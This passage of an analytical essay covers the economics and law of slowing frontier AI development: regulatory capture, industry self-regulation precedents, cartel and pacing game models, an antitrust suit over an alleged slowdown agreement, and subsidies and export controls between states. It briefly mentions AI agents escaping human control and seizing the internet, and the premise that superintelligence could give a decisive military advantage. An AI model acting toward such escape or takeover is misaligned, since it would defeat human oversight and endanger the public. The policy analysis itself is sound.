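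Changes to the text of a law are better evidence. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the additional obligations from $100 million to $500 million. The first change helped the largest developers and the second helped their smaller rivals, so opponents weakened the law without turning it into a barrier to entry.

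### Telling capture from a sincere warning

A company can sincerely believe in a danger and still profit from a rule against it. Its motives are hard to observe, but one can look at whom the rules it supports would burden. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped pass SB 53. The law's heaviest duties apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals but not to smaller developers, whereas a company using regulation to keep out startups would want the opposite.

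Amodei's newer proposal is harder to judge. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favoritism. Open-weight models would probably have a harder time passing, because users can remove their safeguards. That may reflect a real difference in danger, but blocking them would also remove a cheap competitor to Anthropic.

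Independent measurements can help distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic wanted to block open-weight models that outside testers found harmless, regulatory capture would be the better explanation. Government testers rated the open-weight Kimi K3 well below the frontier in hacking, so a rule based on measured hacking skill would have restricted Anthropic's best model before Kimi K3.

How a company reacts when such a power costs it money also helps show whether its support is sincere. On the day Anthropic lost access to its two best models, it objected to the government's evidence and process but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law. This is weak evidence of sincerity, since changing its position that day would have been embarrassing. Stronger evidence would be continued support for a specific bill after it became clear that the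 bill would delay Anthropic more than its rivals.

A company may propose a useful rule for selfish reasons, so its motives do not determine whether the rule is good. Regulators can reduce the danger of regulatory capture by exempting developers whose models pose little risk, paying for tests from a common fund, and choosing the testers themselves. If developers chose the testers, testers might compete by being lenient, as vehicle inspectors did in New York and Chile.

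### When an industry regulates itself

A small group of companies might also supervise each other. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor check them, and create board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They also promised to meet regularly to set best practices (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Elon Musk compared it to "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies grading only their own (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech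 leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026).

American nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees (1994) describes in *Hostages of Each Other* how the utilities realized that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. INPO inspects and grades every plant, and the chief executives learn how each other's plants did. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a utility with a bad grade pays more.

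In 2010, INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had gone from seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. INPO was not solely responsible for the decline, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience. Rees also shows that peer pressure sometimes failed without government intervention. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The plant's top executives left only after the regulator found operators asleep and shut the plant down in 1987.

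The chemical industry had many more companies and much weaker enforcement. Its American trade association started Responsible Care in 1988 and required members to adopt codes of good environmental and safety practice. For more than a decade, it did not require outside inspectors to check whether members followed the codes. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the program.

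The program did better on accidents: in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two researchers estimated that it made them 69% less likely at members' plants. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while most pollution harms other people. Companies seem to have used the program to solve problems that cost them money and neglected others.

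The two industries differ in more than the number of companies. INPO also had inspectors, financial penalties and a regulator that could close a plant, so its success does not prove that a small group will regulate itself well. Like the nuclear utilities, AI developers are few and have a shared reputation to lose. But the White House accord has no common inspector like INPO and no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor. If it works as Responsible Care did, it may reduce accidents that embarrass or disrupt the developers, but have much less effect on risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

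## Agreements among rivals to slow down, and competition law

A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, which is a reason for developers to slow down together. However, an agreement among competitors to hold back their products closely resembles a cartel, and cartels are usually illegal and often collapse.

### Why a slowdown resembles a cartel

Cartel members agree to sell less so that prices rise. Each member can then earn even more by secretly selling more while the others comply. An agreement to develop AI more slowly has the same weakness, because a developer that secretly speeds up can take the lead.

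A cartel becomes less stable as it gains members. Suppose that *n* firms share a yearly profit of $100 million equally. A cheat takes all of it until the others find out, and from then on competition wipes out everyone's profits. If a firm values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, and the others need *k* years to discover the cheating, then cheating doesn't pay as long as

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

With an annual discount factor of δ = 0.9, a cartel of two survives if it discovers cheating within about six and a half years. A cartel of five must do so within about two years, and a cartel of ten within one. Larger cartels need faster detection because a member that cheats risks only a small share of the market and can gain nearly all of it.

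Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) tested how the number of firms affects collusion in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*. They had people run firms in experimental markets and choose how much to produce. In a simple market, a perfect cartel produces 50% of the fully competitive quantity. Firms that each pursue their own interest produce 67% if there are two of them, 75% if there are three, 80% if there are four and 83% if there are five. Some pairs in the experiment produced less than the self-interested quantity. Groups of three produced roughly that quantity, and groups of four or five never colluded and sometimes produced considerably more.

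Four leading developers endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, and the experiment suggests that four is already too many for cooperation. But AI executives can talk to each other and watch each other's releases, which makes cooperation easier than it was in the experiment. A developer that breaks a safety agreement may also endanger itself, whereas a firm that cheats on an ordinary cartel only takes money from the other members.

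### When two firms pause without an agreement

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, uses a game to examine whether fear of a shared disaster can replace a contract. Each of two firms continuously chooses its speed of development, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between those limits. There is no danger unless the more capable firm exceeds the level that safety research can handle, in which case both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

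A firm's profit grows at a rate α when it develops at full speed, and shrinks at a rate β when its rival does, with α greater than β. If the risk above the safe level is a constant λ per year, two comparisons determine what happens:

- **Racing together or pacing together.** If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep to the speed of safety research, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but the risk disappears. Pacing is better for both if λ is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β).
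- **Slowing down while the rival races.** A firm that is ahead can remove the danger for a while by keeping to the safe level until its rival catches up. This costs it (1 − *g*)α of growth, so it gains from doing so if λ is greater than that.

For example, let α be 40% a year, β be 30%, and safety research advance at half of full speed. The thresholds are then 5% and 20%:

| Yearly risk above the safe level | What the firms can settle into |
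|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| Between 5% and 20% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

In the middle range, both firms do better if both pace, but they may race anyway. For example, if the risk is 10% and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year, each firm's future is worth 10 times its current yearly profit when both pace and 6.7 times when both race. But when two firms are level and one slows down, the other sets the frontier by itself, so the slower firm loses ground and is no safer.

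Pacing works in this range if each firm expects the other to respond. A firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits if the danger is serious enough. Once they are level, both develop at the pace of safety research. The firms can sustain this pattern by threatening to race forever if either one breaks it.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because matching its speed then means giving up less growth. In the same example, if safety research advances at three-quarters of full speed, the thresholds fall by half, to 2.5% and 10%. Pacing is harder when safety research is already far behind. A leader may then prefer to keep racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while the danger continued.

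### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

Developers often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm can cheat by racing throughout the delay while its rival keeps to the safe speed. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead it can keep.

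With the same illustrative numbers, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

| Yearly risk above the safe level | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 6% | 8 months |
| 8% | 2 years |
| 10% | 3 years and 4 months |

Fear of disaster can make up for poor information, but only when the danger is well above the minimum needed for pacing to work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators observe and report on their internal research.

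Some assumptions in Fudenberg and Koh's model make cooperation easier. The model has only two firms, and safety research advances at the same speed whatever they spend on it. In Gan's model, adding a second rival removes the incentive to respond when one developer slows slightly. But Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care only about their own profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the public's losses.

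In the model, each firm slows down because it can see that the other has, without any agreement between them. American competition law generally allows companies to behave alike if each decides for itself. But when racing and pacing are both stable, firms that are racing need some way to switch to pacing. The simplest way is to discuss it with each other, but such discussions raise problems under competition law.

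### The call to pace the frontier

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he warned that AI agents outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months, and set out a three-point plan for slowing down. His proposals included giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to frontier developers, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports. Fudenberg and Koh recommend this kind of outside monitoring.

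Amodei foresaw the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or "at least enable" them by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). He also wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly endorsed the idea on the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces Altman's post, in which he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. He did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption from antitrust (competition) law.

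Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Asianet Newsable adds that the talks seemed to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow development.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

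On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money. In a passage of the complaint quoted by CBS News, they accuse the companies of trying to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

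According to ETV Bharat, the subscribers object only to a private agreement between companies to slow down. They accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety reasons, and that companies may ask Congress or a government agency for regulation or an exemption. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model in late September over safety concerns. By the subscribers' reasoning, this delay was legal if OpenAI decided on it alone.

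They therefore have to prove an agreement. Their main evidence is that the leaders of three companies endorsed a competitor's proposal within hours. They also point to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees, as a sign that the coordination began earlier. Lehane's remark about several weeks of talks may also help them, because it shows that three of the companies were in private contact.

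The terms of the alleged agreement are less clear. Altman's specific promise was about evaluators. None of the endorsements included a speed limit or a date before which nobody would release a model. OpenAI presented a large set of new products 11 days after the subscribers sued. An agreement can be illegal even if the parties break it, but a court would need to find more than a shared opinion that the industry is moving too fast.

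### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Smaller developers had a different complaint, that a slowdown would favor the leading companies. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power, money and customers. Perplexity, another AI company, advised being skeptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own position.

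Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, warned that smaller rivals might have to sell to a dominant company or close. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chair, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He compared them to "moat digging", meaning attempts to keep out new competitors.

Whether a slowdown protects incumbents depends on whom it binds. If every developer stops, Bellamy's institute stays six months behind throughout the freeze, while the leaders keep signing up customers. If only the leaders stop, the institute catches up in six months. If the leaders continue at half speed and the institute at full speed, it catches up in a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, pacing also means that the leader gives up its lead, so it is hardly a strategy for protecting incumbents.

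The smaller companies still have reason to worry about a slowdown that the leaders design. A limit on the most capable models would bind only the leaders at first, but they might prefer a limit on everyone's progress. A slowdown would also save the leaders a lot of money on training, which they could spend on sales or computing power. A fair agreement would at least have to let developers below the frontier continue at full speed. But if several more developers reached the frontier as a result, the agreement would have more members and become harder to maintain.

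### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29 did not limit anyone's speed. It recommends four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other computer systems.
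2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these teams and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord has no penalties, though it mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

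The accord is fairly safe under competition law because each company still decides when to train and release its models. For the same reason, Gan expects it not to change how fast the companies move. It also does little to help rivals monitor each other, because each company's auditors report to its own board and competitors would not necessarily learn that it had secretly sped up. Antitrust lawyers would watch the companies' regular meetings on safety standards most closely.

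### What the Sherman Act forbids

The subscribers' case rests on the Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, whose first section forbids agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints, and they have two ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal "per se", which means a court does not ask whether they caused harm. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide customers for no purpose except to avoid competing. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, usually in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The defendants can then show that it also had benefits for competition, such as making a new product possible. If they succeed,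 the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefits.

Avoiding a catastrophe does not obviously count as a benefit in the second step, which is a problem for AI developers. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous construction. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

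That reasoning is very close to the subscribers' argument. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, thinks the engineers' case may prevent courts from weighing lost competition against safety at all. Developers could reply that a safer model is a better product, a benefit competition law recognizes. That reply is weaker when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm people other than their customers, which is the main reason for slowing down.

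Companies that lost a private antitrust suit over a slowdown would owe three times the damages. If a court found that the slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the damages would be $240 million, and the companies would pay $720 million.

### From safety standards to limits on output

Companies can cooperate on a lot of safety work without restricting competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, compares this cooperation to sharing information about hackers. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that exchanging technical details of attacks and defenses was unlikely to break antitrust law, as long as companies did not exchange information about prices, output, costs or strategy. Sharing reports of AI incidents, weaknesses in models and ways to stop misuse is similar. Discussions of release dates, training budgets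 and the pace of progress carry much more antitrust risk, because companies compete on these things.

Suppose five developers each promise to run the same test of a model's hacking skills before releasing it. One with an excellent safety team may finish in three weeks, while another takes three months. They still compete, and the developer with the better safety team has an advantage. If they instead promise not to release a model before June, that developer gains nothing from its team's skill. The second agreement limits output directly and may be illegal per se.

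In a harder case between these two, the five developers might promise not to release any model that fails the test until they have fixed it. This could delay several products, but only the dangerous ones, and a developer could avoid the delay by building a safer model. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and look closely at who wrote the test. If the leaders chose a threshold that their own models passed but an open-weight rival's model failed for reasons unrelated to danger, the standard would be a way of excluding competitors.

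Such conditional standards are probably the best chance for a slowdown under existing law. They are less reliable than a speed limit, because they slow development only if the tests detect the danger.

### The case for an exemption

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had proposed an exemption in July, weeks before Amodei's essay. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by writers who helped develop the idea, makes the fullest case for it. They argue that the law already deters useful cooperation, however a court would rule. An engineer who finds a flaw that also affects a competitor's model may need to warn the competitor within hours, but a company lawyer who is unsure of the law will tell the engineer to wait, and official advice can take months. The Justice Department and the FTC also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in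 late 2024 and had not replaced them.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. American companies say that Chinese developers do this on an industrial scale. To detect it, the companies would need to compare suspicious accounts and patterns of use. But the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns.

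The need is more obvious for joint delays. Suppose three developers are each willing to give the government 90 days instead of 30 to examine a new model. A developer that did this alone would lose two months to its rivals. If all three did it, none would fall behind the others, but they would have to agree on it first, and that agreement could be illegal.

Government guidance would not solve this problem, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Subscribers, for example, filed the September lawsuit less than a week after the essay. Earlier guidance, the 2014 statement on hacking, also did not reassure companies enough, so Congress passed an exemption for sharing cybersecurity information the following year.

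Supporters also think that an exemption would make companies more accountable. In a press release from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that companies that can coordinate legally "lose the excuse for staying silent".

The senators' bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies go beyond talking and agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce certain serious risks, including weapons, loss of control and dangerous self-improvement. They would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that safety was their "exclusive purpose", though an insubstantial part of their action could serve another purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely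 to increase the overall risk.

These conditions make abuse harder, but they also reduce the certainty that supporters want. Almost any joint delay would save the companies money, so plaintiffs could argue that saving money was one of its purposes. The companies might spend years in court before learning whether they were protected. The notices to the Justice Department would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers and smaller competitors might not know what the companies had agreed to do. The companies could start without the department's approval.

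An exemption alone would also not make a slowdown stable. The bill does not require anyone to join and sets no penalty for leaving. The exemption might still help indirectly, because courts refuse to enforce illegal contracts but could enforce a legal one, and because companies could openly agree on how to check each other's progress.

### The case against an exemption

Many competition experts think existing law already permits the useful kinds of cooperation. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. He adds that AI companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, points out that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products. Stanley Woodward, the current head of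 the antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern, according to Mondaq.

Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce rejected an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the government. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another worried that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas officials can easily change or withdraw guidance. A third argued that frontier developers have shown that their incentives do not lead to safety, so the right policy is regulation before release.

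Regulation is the strongest alternative to a private agreement. A law can bind every developer, including those that would refuse to join such an agreement, and it can punish cheating. Elected officials rather than competitors would decide how much to slow down, after hearing from customers and smaller companies. The lawsuit would not be an obstacle, since the subscribers accept regulation. However, regulation requires a government willing to act, and Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown.

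In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) side with the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly power. They call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. They instead want a structure for safety talks that could operate until the US government provides real leadership.

The two sides disagree more about delay than about sharing information. Clear guidance on sharing warnings about flaws and attacks would probably be enough for most purposes, and OpenAI was willing to hold talks without any new protection. Supporters of an exemption are right that guidance cannot remove the legal risk of a joint delay, but a joint delay is the kind of cooperation that competitors can most easily abuse. An exemption that required public notice and government approval would reduce this danger but make it harder to act quickly.

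### The exemption and the FTC inquiry since September

Reports differ on how far the senators' proposal got. According to Asianet Newsable, Bloomberg's source said in mid-September that it had become part of the annual defense bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but also described them as having "sought" to do so. In October, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

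The House had passed its version of the defense bill, but a vote to begin debate in the Senate failed in July, and the Senate had still not started by early November, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. Any proposal that Congress does not pass before the new session in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised more oversight of AI companies, but it is unclear what AI legislation they will pursue, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

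The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry concerns unfair and deceptive practices, and probably harm from rogue AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. It began before the essay was published and does not concern the alleged agreement to slow down. The commission planned to demand information from the companies and testimony from their executives. It could therefore press each company to be more careful, although its chair opposes letting the companies coordinate on caution.

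## How subsidies, export controls and closed markets act on a race between states

An American law or agreement to slow down would not bind Chinese developers, and no authority can impose a common rule on both governments. Each government can still change the race by subsidizing its own developers, withholding inputs from the other side, or closing its market. A measure that looks sensible to one government can leave both countries worse off if the other does the same.

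### Why two states subsidize when both lose by it

The standard economic argument for subsidizing an industry against foreign rivals is strategic trade theory, which James Brander and Barbara Spencer developed in the early 1980s. It applies to industries with a few large firms, where one country can take profits from another. *Strategic trade policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) uses Boeing and Airbus as an example. Suppose a new aircraft earns its maker 50 if only one company builds it, but each loses 5 if both do. If Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 6, Airbus makes money whatever Boeing does, so Airbus enters, Boeing stays out, and Europe wins a market worth 50 by spending 6. The promise works only if Europe makes it first and Boeing believes it.

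The result is different when both companies can make a profit and both governments can pay. Spencer and Brander give these payoffs, after subtracting the cost of the subsidies:

| | United States does not subsidize | United States subsidizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Europe does not subsidize** | 25 each | Europe 5, United States 35 |
| **Europe subsidizes** | Europe 35, United States 5 | 10 each |

Each government does better by subsidizing, whatever the other does. A government that subsidizes gets 35 instead of 25 if the other doesn't, and 10 instead of 5 if the other does. Both therefore subsidize, and each gets 10 instead of the 25 it would get if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Spencer and Brander see it as a reason for trade agreements that forbid such subsidies.

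Research subsidies, which are closer to AI policy, have the same problem. In Spencer and Brander's *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, each country has a reason to subsidize, but the subsidies leave the countries jointly worse off. A subsidy in one country commits the domestic firm to more research and leads the foreign firm to do less. The danger in an AI race is that the foreign government matches the subsidy.

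In the aircraft example, part of what the two countries lose goes to airlines elsewhere through lower prices. An AI subsidy war would also give customers better models sooner, but it would expose everyone to the added risk. Suppose each subsidy speeds up development enough to add 4 to each country's expected damage. Both governments still subsidize, and each ends up with 2. If each subsidy adds between 5 and 10, each government wants to subsidize only if the other doesn't. Above 10, neither has a reason to subsidize. A shared danger can therefore stop a subsidy war, but only if it is large and each government believes that its own subsidy adds to it.

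The theory also gives governments reasons not to subsidize. If firms compete mainly on price, the best policy is usually a tax on exports. A tax can also be best when there are more domestic than foreign firms. A government would have to know an industry very well to choose correctly between a subsidy and a tax. But these reasons concern profits, and they will not restrain a government that wants AI for its military.

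### When cheaper computing buys speed and when it buys safety

A developer that gets cheaper chips can use them for safety work as well as for speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model to find out which effect is larger. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all the developers' performance. Safety is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster:

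performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α ÷ *p*^θ

Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the computing power used for each, *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how strongly each kind of work responds to more computing. The key number, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. A high θ means a large "safety tax", the extra cost of a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one. If customers buy only safe products, as with self-driving cars, θ may be close to zero or even negative.

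When the developers are identical, cheaper computing reduces the risk of disaster if θ is below α/β and increases it if θ is above α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. A developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster gets four times as much computing power and divides it in the same proportions as before. Its performance doubles. Its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 85% if θ is 0.5 and falls to 74% if θ is 1.5.

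If two governments both subsidize computing, it becomes cheaper for both sides, so the effect on safety depends on θ. There is little evidence about how large θ is. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which training language models to be helpful and training them to be harmless scaled similarly with model size, but chatbots trained to be harmless are very different from systems that could cause a catastrophe.

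If a subsidy to one developer is large enough, the others can hardly compete, and the favored developer can win while spending heavily on safety. In the model, the risk of disaster then falls towards zero. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, because it speeds up one developer without removing the pressure from the others. Even a large subsidy may not reduce the risk if the developer wants more capable AI for its own sake and not just to beat its rivals.

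Jensen and colleagues imagine a single sponsor who wants safety and can choose whom to support. But two rival governments would each support their own developer. If both tried to pay for an unbeatable lead, neither would get one, and the result would again be cheap computing on both sides.

Subsidizing a country's own developers does not always make a race safer, even if they are more responsible than their rivals, as governments often say. The subsidy helps if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If the favored developer is only somewhat more careful, the rival may cut corners to keep up, and the favored developer may be unable to make up for it. In some calculations, subsidizing the less careful developer is safer, because the careful one gives up less safety when it falls behind than the other would.

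An export control makes computing more expensive for the rival, whereas a subsidy would make it cheaper. The model gives such controls some support. Unless θ is low, the first cuts in the price of one developer's chips reduce safety, so raising the price over the same range improves it. Jensen and colleagues tested these results numerically for many values but did not prove them, and most of the calculations include only two developers.

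### What a closed market changes

Closing a national market changes prices and also separates the two countries' industries. The most direct loss is mutual dependence. A country that can buy its rival's best models gains something when the rival succeeds, and a country that sells to its rival loses customers if the rival's economy collapses. In the race models, this dependence lowers enmity and makes both sides more careful. But it also lets the supplier threaten to cut off supply, so a country that fears this may start to build its own industry while trade is still open.

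Closing the market then helps that industry grow. Suppose a chip costs $10 billion to develop. If foreign competition limits the domestic maker to 200,000 sales, development adds $50,000 to the cost of each chip. If the market closes and sales rise to a million, it adds only $10,000. The economist Paul Krugman described this effect in 1984 as import protection that promotes exports. An export control can have the same effect without any decision by the importing country, because it removes the foreign competitor.

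Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, disputes that export controls do much to speed up Chinese chipmaking. It points out that China began its large chip programs years before the controls, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures are good evidence that China cannot replace American chips soon, but weaker evidence that the controls do not encourage it to try, since Huawei could be growing quickly and still lose ground to Nvidia.

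A closed market can also weaken regulation. If a country relies on one or two domestic developers, a safety rule that delays them delays the whole country, and customers who dislike an unsafe product cannot switch to a foreign one. But developers that depend on the state for chips and customers cannot easily refuse its orders. A government that cares about safety could therefore find national champions easier to control than international companies, while one that mainly wants to win would be more likely to exempt them from safety rules.

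### Whether it is safer to see the rival's progress

When two countries stop trading chips, hiring each other's researchers and using each other's models, each knows less about what the other can do. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies whether that is dangerous. Its model adds luck to that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the team with the best performance always wins. A number *m*, the race's "decisiveness", determines how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. If one state's performance is 0.1 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 52% when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50.

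More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Knowing each other's capabilities makes states compete less if they are far apart, but leads them to cut corners on safety if they are close. The second effect is larger only when the race is very decisive. In one of the paper's examples, open knowledge of capabilities is safer when the decisiveness parameter *m* is below about 6. A secret program is therefore more dangerous than a visible one when luck matters a lot.

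The paper illustrates these effects with four cases from the Cold War:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities hidden** | South Africa's nuclear program: little racing | Missile race of the 1950s: intense racing |
| **Capabilities known** | Space race after Sputnik: intense racing | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: little racing |

In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and knew the Soviet Union had only four, but it still built more than 1,000 by 1965. Better information in 1957 might have prevented some of this buildup, although it continued after the error became clear. By contrast, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States knew it was slightly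 behind, and it launched its own satellite within four months.

Four selected cases can illustrate a theory but not test it. South Africa's secrecy avoided a race, but it also let the country assemble six nuclear weapons, so it is a poor model for safety.

The model also assumes that states choose only once. When states try to hold each other to a slowdown, each must be able to tell whether the other is cheating, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder, as Fudenberg and Koh found for companies. Closure can therefore be harmless or even helpful between two states that are close in capability and racing anyway, but it is a serious obstacle if they want to stop.

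Danger also rises if the losing state can cause a disaster with its own tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that each state then invests less in safety, because it alone bears the burden of its precautions while both states benefit. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, an enmity of 0.9 and equal responsibility for the risk reduce safety to 55% of what it would be if only the winner's system were dangerous. This figure applies only if safety is below its maximum in both scenarios.

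### The Manhattan Trap

Some American advisers want the government to go beyond subsidies. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it.

They grant two assumptions to those who want to race. The first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and governments are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman then derive three dangers from these assumptions:

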